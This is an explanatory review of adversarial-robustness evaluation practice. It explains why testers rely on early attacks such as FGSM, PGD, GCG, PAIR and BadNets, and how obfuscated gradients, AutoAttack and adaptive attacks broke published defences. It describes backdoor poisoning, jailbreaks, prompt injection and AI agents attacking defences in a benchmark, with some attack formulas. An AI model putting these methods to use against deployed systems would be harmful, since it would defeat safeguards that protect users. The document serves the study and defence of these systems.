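# Why robustness evaluations keep using early attacks when stronger ones exist

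## What a robustness test measures, and what makes one attack stronger than another

A robustness test measures how often a machine-learning model fails when somebody is trying to make it fail. Ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate. For an image classifier, testers show it a few thousand pictures it has not seen and count the wrong labels. Robustness is harder to estimate because it depends on the worst input an opponent could pick, and nobody can try every input. So testers run an attack, a procedure that produces inputs intended to cause a failure, and count how often it works. Much of the research goes back to 2013, when researchers showed that changes too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network name the wrong object in a photograph. Similar tests now cover chat models that users try to talk into giving dangerous help, and software agents that read hostile web pages.

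The result of a robustness test depends heavily on which attack the tester runs, and many testers run an old one. The best-known case is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a 2014 attack on image classifiers that takes a single step. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) said that FGSM was never meant as a strong test and that nobody should use it as the only one. Ian Goodfellow, who helped invent FGSM, was a co-author. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still used FGSM as its primary gradient-based test, while noting that projected gradient descent (PGD), a 2017 attack that takes many small steps, is substantially stronger.

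### The parts of a test

A test starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. In the usual threat model for an image classifier, the attacker can change each pixel by at most a small amount, ε, and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. An attack that changes pixels by more than ε does not break the defence, because the claim of robustness covers only changes up to ε.

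Other threats have to be stated differently. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and these make the model act against its user's intent. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger, so the attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the inputs.

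The defence is whatever the developer adds to make attacks fail, such as extra training, an input filter or a warning in the model's standing instructions. The test also needs a success criterion. This is simple for images, because the label is either right or wrong, but for chat models a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further separates black-box attackers who see the model's probabilities from those who see only its final text.

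In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even when the whole system falls into enemy hands, so long as the key stays secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system", and it is security engineers' standard answer to how much an attacker should know about a defence. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They say a defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. This allows a defence to use fresh random numbers for each input, but not to add one fixed random vector to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtraction.

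Attacks come in several kinds. A static attack replays a fixed set of inputs written earlier. An optimisation attack searches for a new input against the model under test. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the particular defence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box ones, but the distinction is useful because a tester can have full access to the weights and still run a stock algorithm on its default settings, as Nasr and colleagues find in many papers on language-model defences. A person who knows how a filter works can also write prompts to evade it without access to the weights.

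Two figures summarise the outcome. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly under attack, and it is always measured at a particular ε. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, changed ε from the value used by a standard leaderboard, all ten classifiers they compared on ImageNet, a large photo collection, moved at least two places in the ranking. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted goals, such as getting an answer to one forbidden request, that an attack achieves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, think the name is misleading because an attacker who needs hundreds of tries to get one harmful answer can score the same as one who gets it at once.

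### Why the test bounds robustness from one side

Take a single forbidden request. Either some input that the threat model permits will get the model to comply, or none will. An attack tries some of the permitted inputs. If one works, the tester knows that the request is breakable. If none works, an untried input still might. Summed over all the requests in the test, this gives

measured ASR ≤ worst-case ASR

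where the worst-case ASR is what a perfect attacker would reach on the same requests. For robust accuracy the inequality turns round, and the measured figure is at least as high as the true one. Adding more attacks, and counting a request as broken if any of them works, can raise the measured ASR but never lower it.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the two quantities "obscurity" in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. A model with high obscurity has many inputs that would break it but that the chosen attack fails to find. One defence they tested, which cleaned up each image before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and 0% under theirs. According to Scionis and colleagues, high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the usual tests cannot distinguish the two.

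Suppose a company tests a defended chat model on 100 forbidden requests. An old attack succeeds on 4 of them, the same attack with more compute succeeds on 40, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeds on 90. If the company runs only the first test, it will accurately report an ASR of 4% for that attack, but the worst-case ASR is at least 90%, and an untried attack may succeed on the other 10 requests. If the old attack had instead succeeded on 60 requests, the company would have known that the worst-case ASR was at least 60% and could have rejected the defence without looking for a better attack.

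Failing an old attack is therefore much more informative than passing it. A pass still has some value, since many real attackers are lazy, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters which stop only unsophisticated attempts have some practical value. But the 4% then describes only attackers who give up after the old attack, and anyone relying on it has to argue that the attackers who matter would give up there too.

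Only a proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues note that proofs typically cover a specific set of examples and don't extend to other inputs. Proofs are even more limited for chat models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a guaranteed ceiling on vulnerability, but it holds only for attacks that stay within a fixed small distance of the original input, and jailbreaks and prompt injections have no such limit. Testers therefore have to attack the model, and the best result a defence can get is that they, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

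There is one catch in the inequality: it assumes that the judge is right. Chouldechova and colleagues write out what happens otherwise. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured ASR = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

where the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With a false positive rate of 5%, a model that nobody can break still shows an ASR of 5%. The 4 successes in the invented example could all be errors of this kind. Repeated tries make it worse. If the errors are independent, 20 tries per request will produce at least one false alarm on 64% of the requests.

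*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. False alarms especially inflated the measured success of Best-of-N, an attack that samples many answers and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. The human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged, so the sample overrepresents hard cases and probably makes the judges look worse than they are on ordinary output. Even so, a measured attack success rate is a safe lower bound only after someone has checked the successes.

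### Three meanings of "stronger"

When people call one attack stronger than another, they may mean that it is a later algorithm, that it is the same algorithm with more compute or better tuning, or that somebody has adapted it to the defence. People often confuse these, though each can occur without the others. In the invented example, the jump from 4% to 40% came from compute and the jump from 40% to 90% came from adaptation. Neither required a newer algorithm, so a critic who blamed the 4% on the attack's age would have been wrong.

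Claims that a newer attack is stronger come mostly from the people who developed it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) observes that each new attack on classifiers is said to beat its predecessors, but that the comparisons use different models, implementations and compute budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize one such comparison from jailbreaking. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their new method on a Llama 2 chat model, against 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack from 2023 that searches for a suffix to add to the request. For the new method, they sampled 392 answers per request and counted the most promising one, while for GCG they sampled only one. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 tries will succeed, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

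More compute can make an attack much stronger even when its algorithm stays the same. PAIR, a black-box attack from 2023, uses one language model to rewrite prompts to break another. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested PAIR on 100 requests against Mistral-7B, a small open model, using the three instruction templates released with the attack.

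- With one round of rewriting, the best template reached an ASR of 24%.
- With three rounds, the same template reached 69%.
- With three rounds and all three templates, counting a request as broken if any template worked, the figure was 88%.

All of these are "PAIR", and a later paper could cite any of them as the result for the old attack. The judge was one of the four in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the exact levels deserve some doubt, though it would take very lopsided errors to produce the whole climb from 24 to 88. Even having no algorithm at all can look good with enough tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain, unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and reached 83%. (Some of the requests in that set were fairly innocent.)

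Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack's settings can change its success rate against a classifier by an order of magnitude. They suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate has stopped rising. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. Such an attack doesn't need new techniques. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences with tools already well known in the literature. Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but these were often reused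 from work that broke an earlier defence, without being changed to fit the new one. An attack can therefore be recent, compute-intensive and described as adaptive, and still be weak against the defence being tested.

The table lists some first-generation attacks (the first that testers widely adopted for each kind of threat) and some of their successors. Calling an attack a successor means only that its authors published it later as an improvement.

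| Threat | First-generation attacks | Some successors |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | FGSM (2014) | PGD (2017), Carlini–Wagner attack (2017), AutoAttack (2020) |
| Backdoors | BadNets (2017) | Input-aware dynamic backdoor (2020), WaNet (2021) |
| Jailbreaks | GCG (2023), PAIR (2023) | TAP (2023), COLD-Attack (2024), GCG-REINFORCE (2025) |
| Prompt injection | Fixed hidden instructions (2023) | Search and reinforcement-learning attacks by Nasr and colleagues (2025) |

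The last row fits the scheme least well. Nasr and colleagues say they are not proposing a fundamentally new attack, and credit their results to applying existing ideas carefully and with a large budget.

### Proposed causes

There are five proposed explanations for why testers stay with early attacks:

- Compute: strong attacks are expensive, and even GCG at its usual settings takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find one short suffix.
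- Reproducibility: testers can usually repeat the published results of an early attack, and may fail to do so with a later one.
- Code: early attacks come ready to run in public toolkits, while a tester may have to repair or rebuild a successor.
- Benchmark inertia: a shared benchmark fixes the attacks its makers chose, and later papers keep to them so that their figures are comparable with earlier ones.
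- Incentives: a low ASR makes a new defence or a new model look good, and its authors choose which attacks to run.

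## Image classifiers: from one-step attacks to a standard test

Researchers who work on image classifiers have partly given up the early attacks. Since 2020 they have had a stronger ready-made test called AutoAttack and a public leaderboard that uses it as the standard. It took several rounds of broken defences for researchers to adopt this standard, and some papers still use nothing stronger than FGSM or PGD.

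### One step or many

FGSM fits on one line. Let x be an image, y its correct label and L(x, y) the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets further from y. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the whole budget ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. An attack can usually change each value by at most ε = 8/255, or 8 steps of brightness out of 255. These changes are tiny, but thousands of them add up. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, with slope wᵢ at pixel i, FGSM would raise it by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, the most that any change within this limit could. FGSM is therefore the best possible attack on a linear model, but a neural network is only roughly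 linear, and only close to the original image.

PGD deals with the curvature by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Proj clips any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

A one-pixel example shows how a defence can work against FGSM and fail against PGD. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness steps, and the classifier gives a wrong label when the pixel is 3 steps brighter but the right one again by 8. FGSM goes straight to 8 and misses the error, while PGD moves one step at a time and finds it at 3. A developer can create this pattern by accident, for instance by training a classifier on FGSM images, which teaches it the right answer at exactly the points FGSM reaches. *Evaluating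 Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* describes hardened classifiers that were trained on FGSM images and then did better under FGSM, but that improvement is little evidence of robustness to PGD.

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained classifiers on images altered by the PGD attack instead. This method, adversarial training, is the main defence that later attackers have failed to break.

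### Defences that hid the gradient

PGD also has a weakness, because it needs a gradient that points in a useful direction. By 2018 iterative attacks like PGD were standard in papers on defences, and a new kind of defence stopped them by making the gradient less useful, without making the classifier robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect "obfuscated gradients". Their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Each was attacked under the threat model stated in its own paper. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

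The table gives an example of each way to spoil a gradient.

| What spoils the gradient | Example | How the attackers got round it | Accuracy under the defence authors' attack | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable derivative | Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (with adversarial training) | Ran the real defence forwards, but used a smooth substitute to compute the gradient | 80% | 30% |
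| Randomness | Random resizing and padding of the image | Averaged the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| A very long chain of computation | PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model | Replaced the chain with an approximation when computing the gradient | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding reduced robustness here, since adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy at the same ε. The original results already gave reason for doubt, because a black-box attack had cut accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack had cut it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been faulty.

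Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five such signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds failures that the gradient missed.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

They added that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nonetheless began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that a defence was sound.

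One of the nine defences, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had been tested only with a single gradient step. This was the closest any of the nine evaluations came to relying on FGSM. The defence's accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031 once the attackers took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each. Both changes probably lowered the accuracy, so this is not a clean comparison of FGSM with PGD.

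Two of the nine papers gave the computation required as a reason for not running a stronger attack. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, which proposed the resizing defence, considered an attack over more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". *PixelDefend* ruled out an attack on the whole system partly because of the computation it would take. In both cases, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a feasible approximation that worked. The reason may have been sincere, but both papers overestimated how much computation a successful attack needed.

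### Better advice, and thirteen more broken defences

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines for reviewers and readers as well as people who build defences. Evaluation practice was already improving. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences whose developers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with known tools. They chose papers from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and say they did not select them based on the results. The set is varied but not a random sample, so the fact that all thirteen were broken does not give a failure rate for all defences of the period.

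Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the defence papers. Usually they kept plain gradient descent and changed the loss function so that a higher loss actually brought the image closer to being misclassified. Many of the defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't find the failures, the model doesn't learn to resist them.

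Missing code can't explain these failures, because the source code of all thirteen defences was public or available on request. Ignorance of newer attacks can't explain them either. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers that break defences are partly to blame, because they usually describe only the attack that finally worked and not how the researchers found it. Incentives may also have played a part, since an author whose defence has survived three attacks has little reason to spend a month on a fourth. But the thirteen cases don't show whether incentives or a lack of skill was responsible.

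The paper's main message was that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A month later, another team published an attack that did not have to be adapted to each defense.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines got their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without new tuning for each defence. They also wrote that most papers relied solely on PGD or on weaker versions of it, such as FGSM.

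PGD as people normally ran it had two faults. The step size was fixed, and a poor choice could leave the search stuck no matter how many steps it took. The usual loss, cross-entropy, also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every decision the same, but it makes the classifier appear so confident that the gradient PGD follows rounds to zero in computer arithmetic.

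AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD-CE is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a new loss. It aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
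- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also aiming at nine labels.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search of 5,000 queries.

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form it is

DLR = −(score of y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The numerator is the classifier's margin of safety. Dividing by the denominator cancels any factor common to all the scores, so scaling them up no longer hides the gradient.

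Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, with the same settings throughout. For all but one model, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation. AutoAttack also found a lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine further tests of randomised defences.

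Four of the CIFAR-10 models show why the ensemble needed different kinds of attack. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, and the names are of the teams that developed the defences.

| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
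| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the model by Pang and colleagues, the search barely worked with cross-entropy, but with the new loss it caused the model to misclassify every image. FAB had no success against the model by Xiao and colleagues, where the black-box attack did best.

Early attacks can give a figure that is nearly right or very wrong. Madry's model, in the first row, does not mask its gradients, and the original evaluation overstated its robustness by only 3 points. For the last two models, the error was more than 30 points.

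AutoAttack's lack of tuning helped its adoption. Testers could get a respectable result without being experts in attacks, and authors with an interest in the outcome could not choose a step size that happened to weaken the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diversity, and describes it as a response to the 2019 guidelines. Those guidelines also asked for adaptive attacks, which AutoAttack does not provide. Croce and Hein proposed it only as "the minimal test for any new defense".

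They judged that the full set of attacks takes about as much compute as the defence papers had used on average. With the settings above, an image that resists every attack takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries, compared with a single gradient step for FGSM.

### The leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack a standard test. Its leaderboard ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, at a fixed ε for each dataset. The organisers normally run the test themselves on submitted models, and they mark a result as unverified if the submitters ran it and haven't shared the model. Anyone can also run the same test on a new classifier with a few lines of code.

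The organisers restricted which models could enter so that one attack would be enough to test them. A model must have generally nonzero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules excluded most of the tricks that had fooled testers in 2018. The organisers admit that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but say they preferred reliable figures to accepting every kind of defence.

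The leaderboard also includes results from adaptive attacks, with one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy found by any method. AutoAttack also checks for one of the 2018 warning signs by printing a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks. The model by Xiao and colleagues prompted this rule. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it with 30 restarts instead of one, the model's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

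For image classifiers, benchmark inertia helps keep a strong attack in use, though elsewhere it may do the same for weak ones. Authors who want a place on the RobustBench leaderboard have to test their models against AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

### Has AutoAttack become the new early attack?

AutoAttack is more than six years old, and researchers have proposed successors. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced the hand-picked ensemble with one that a program assembles. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature, cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, though this count doesn't show by how much.

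RobustBench's organisers promised to replace AutoAttack if another tuning-free attack consistently did better with similar compute. Other attacks have had little room to improve on it for the models the leaderboard admits, so inertia may not be why it has survived. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in an early version of the leaderboard, adding another strong attack lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.06 points.

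Outside those limits AutoAttack can be badly wrong. The clearest case is "ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its authors tested it with AutoAttack and found high robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it again on 100 CIFAR-10 images:

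- AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy.
- Plain PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%.
- PGD against a copy of the model with a simpler rule for combining predictions, replayed on the real one, left 32.6%.
- Averaging over the randomness as well left 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss brought it down to 11.3%.

So an attack from 2017, given enough steps, beat the 2020 one. The defence is randomised, which RobustBench's rules exclude, and AutoAttack comes with warnings for such cases. A quick check would also have caught the problem. Zhang and colleagues altered the classifier to guarantee that every image had a successful attack nearby, and the original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images.

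The attackers also made a mistake in an earlier version of their report, where a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. The attackers now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

Other randomised defences show the same weakness. *ADBM* (2024) compared attacks on defences that clean images with a random process, and found that PGD with averaged gradients did significantly better than AutoAttack with the same amount of averaging. The likely reason is that noise disrupts AutoAttack's automatic step size, the feature that made it easy to adopt.

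Some recent defences exploit a loophole that doesn't depend on randomness, by adding a dummy class for the attack to fall into. AutoAttack pushes the image into the dummy class and counts the changed label as a success, but the defence can still recover the right answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that standard attacks seriously overestimate the robustness of these defences because the attacks aim at the wrong target.

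Some authors have also mistaken AutoAttack for an adaptive attack. The paper on Sabre, a defence that appeared at a major security conference in 2024, claimed robustness to adaptive attacks. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), this claim meant that AutoAttack did no better than PGD. But AutoAttack's inventors had described it and adaptive attacks as complementary tests. Fixing one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence.

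Some authors now run AutoAttack out of habit, though it is a much better default than FGSM. A high score is good evidence of robustness for the kind of model AutoAttack was built for. For a defence that uses randomness, runs a loop or redefines the labels, it is weak evidence until someone has tried an adaptive attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that research on AutoAttack's weaknesses is scarce, so there may be more of them.

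### Papers that still stop at FGSM or PGD

Recent papers that use only the older attacks, or use them as the main test, are easy to find. *Robust Image Classification* (2024) built its defence around FGSM and PGD. It also said that the performance of Madry's adversarial training against more sophisticated attacks "remains less explored", although Croce and Hein had measured it at 44% four years earlier. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a comparison kept simple so that students could follow it, used FGSM and PGD, and cited the warnings against relying on one attack as its reason for using both.

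*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD for its main results and AutoAttack as a check. It cited complaints that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters if the system has a detector, but it is no reason to expect FGSM to get closer to the worst case. In two of the training setups, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD and stayed the same under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

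In medical imaging, *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* cites a survey that found researchers often choose FGSM, PGD and related attacks because they consider them the most effective, and compare most new attacks with them.

These examples don't show how often each attack is used, and the available claims about popularity conflict. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* calls FGSM the most widely used method of evaluation, whereas Croce and Hein said the same of PGD in 2020. The examples do suggest that the old attacks persist most where robustness is one measurement among many, or where the researchers come from another field. Lack of code is a poor explanation, since AutoAttack is free and easy to run. Limited compute is a better explanation for studies that have to test many models.

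### Language models as attackers

If testers lack the expert labour to adapt attacks, AI agents might supply it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on published defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. They searched more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 1,652 that might propose a defence against altered images, then to 211 that certainly did, had public code and differed enough from one another. They could get only 46 to run. Most of the rest failed after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Testers may therefore be unable to re-examine an old defence with any attack.

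The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations. The team added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent had to get each defence running, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend the attack to PGD. FGSM makes sense here as a quick check that the gradient points in a useful direction. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level.

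Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version, got 31 of the 51 defences running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11, or 21%. When PGD failed after FGSM had worked, the cause was obfuscated gradients, which the model never managed to diagnose. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

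In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the course exercises. An ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so agents can probably break more now. Even these scores weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The team warns that a success in the benchmark is not a definitive break, because it may have run some defences with poor settings.

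### Why a standard attack was possible

AutoAttack depends on an agreed budget. With ε fixed at 8/255, every attack searches the same set of images, so the one that lowers a model's accuracy more is always the better attack. But the budget is artificial, since a real attacker could rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. Croce and colleagues say a good score does not guarantee safety in use.

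The standard test also depends on a usable gradient. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the slope of the loss towards an image the model misclassifies. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is why algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, break image defences far more effectively than any person could, while in most of computer security people still devise the best attacks. When the gradient is missing or misleading, the standard test needs an expert again.

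Finally, an attack's success is easy to check, so a program can run four attacks on thousands of images and keep the worst result without accumulating a judge's errors. Text still has no equivalent of AutoAttack, and *Position* (2025), which argues that research on language-model robustness is making no progress, says that the problems in that field are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than those for images.

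## Backdoor defences: a count of which attacks 183 papers used

The evidence on image classifiers consists of examples, which can't show how common a practice is. For backdoors, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) provide a count. Their critical survey, *SoK*, recorded how each of 183 papers on backdoor defences tested its defence. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

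In both attacks, the attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to a single target class. The BadNets trigger is a small patch of fixed pixels that always sits in the same place. Blended mixes a faint second picture, t, into the whole image x:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · t

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker alters 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The model still learns to classify ordinary images, but it also learns to put images containing the trigger in the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model puts in that class.

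These attacks leave traces. The labels are wrong, the trigger is always the same and often visible, and poisoned images tend to group together in the model's internal features, the intermediate values it uses to compute an answer. Later attacks remove some of these traces. Clean-label attacks, such as SIG (2019) and Narcissus (2023), alter only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. The input-aware attack (2020) generates a different trigger for each image, and WaNet (2021) warps the image too slightly for people to notice. Adap-Blend and SSDT, two of the attacks in the backdoor-detection paper *BAN* (2024), make clean and poisoned images harder to tell apart in the internal features.

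A later attack may hide one trace but leave another. According to Abad and colleagues, WaNet is stealthy in the image but not in the features, while Adap-Blend is stealthy in the features but not in the image. Testers can rank attacks on image classifiers at a fixed ε, but backdoor research has no equivalent, so which attack is stronger depends on what the defence examines.

### What the survey counted

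Abad and colleagues covered four security conferences (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, CVPR and AAAI) from 2018 to 2025. They added two defences published elsewhere because other papers often used them for comparison. They read the papers by hand and recorded details such as attacks, datasets, poisoning rates and code in a spreadsheet.

| What they recorded | Result |
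|---|---|
| Number of attacks tested | Usually one to five |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | About 58% (AI venues 55%, security venues 67%) |
| Tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tested on ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) | About 20% |
| Reported how stealthy the attacks were | 9 of 183 |
| Released the defence's code | About 80% |

The survey lists SIG as the newest of the five most-used attacks and dates it to 2021. SIG is actually from 2019. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) gives the correct year, yet still lists both SIG and BadNets among its "state-of-the-art" attacks. Either way, none of the top five is later than 2021. About three quarters of the surveyed papers appeared in 2023 or later, so most authors had at least two years to adopt a newer attack.

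The ranking doesn't show how many papers tested only the old attacks, because a paper that tested BadNets alongside an attack from 2024 still adds one to the total for BadNets. Abad and colleagues say that only a small fraction of defence papers used recent attacks, but they give no figure. They also say that researchers largely overlook clean-label attacks, which is a little too strong, since SIG is a clean-label attack.

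Some of the survey's summaries overstate its data. The introduction says that authors almost never test against adaptive attackers, although 58% considered one. The conclusion says that 73% of defences were tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the introduction leaves out "only". Most papers used three datasets, so the introduction's version is more likely to be right.

Even 58% is low compared with research on image classifiers, where Tramèr and colleagues estimated that by 2020 nearly all defence papers included an adaptive attack. One might expect the difference between AI and security venues, since security researchers are used to assuming that the enemy knows the system. But the survey includes only about 50 papers from security venues, so the 12-point gap amounts to about six papers. Considering an adaptive attacker is also a weak standard, which most of the thirteen defences that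 Tramèr and colleagues broke had met.

### Newer triggers and harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences themselves, against BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (2021) and Narcissus. They used four model architectures, three datasets and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The 2,798 successful runs, not counting two detectors that they tested separately, took more than 170 days of computing.

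Harder data made the biggest difference. On MNIST, the defences NAD and PDB held the attack success rate (ASR) to about 10–18% and kept clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary images) above 90%. On ImageNet-1K, NAD left the classifier with 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, and PDB failed to finish. Only Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, worked at that scale. It kept the ASR at or below about 1% and clean accuracy at 66–80%, but on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, it reduced clean accuracy to about 12%.

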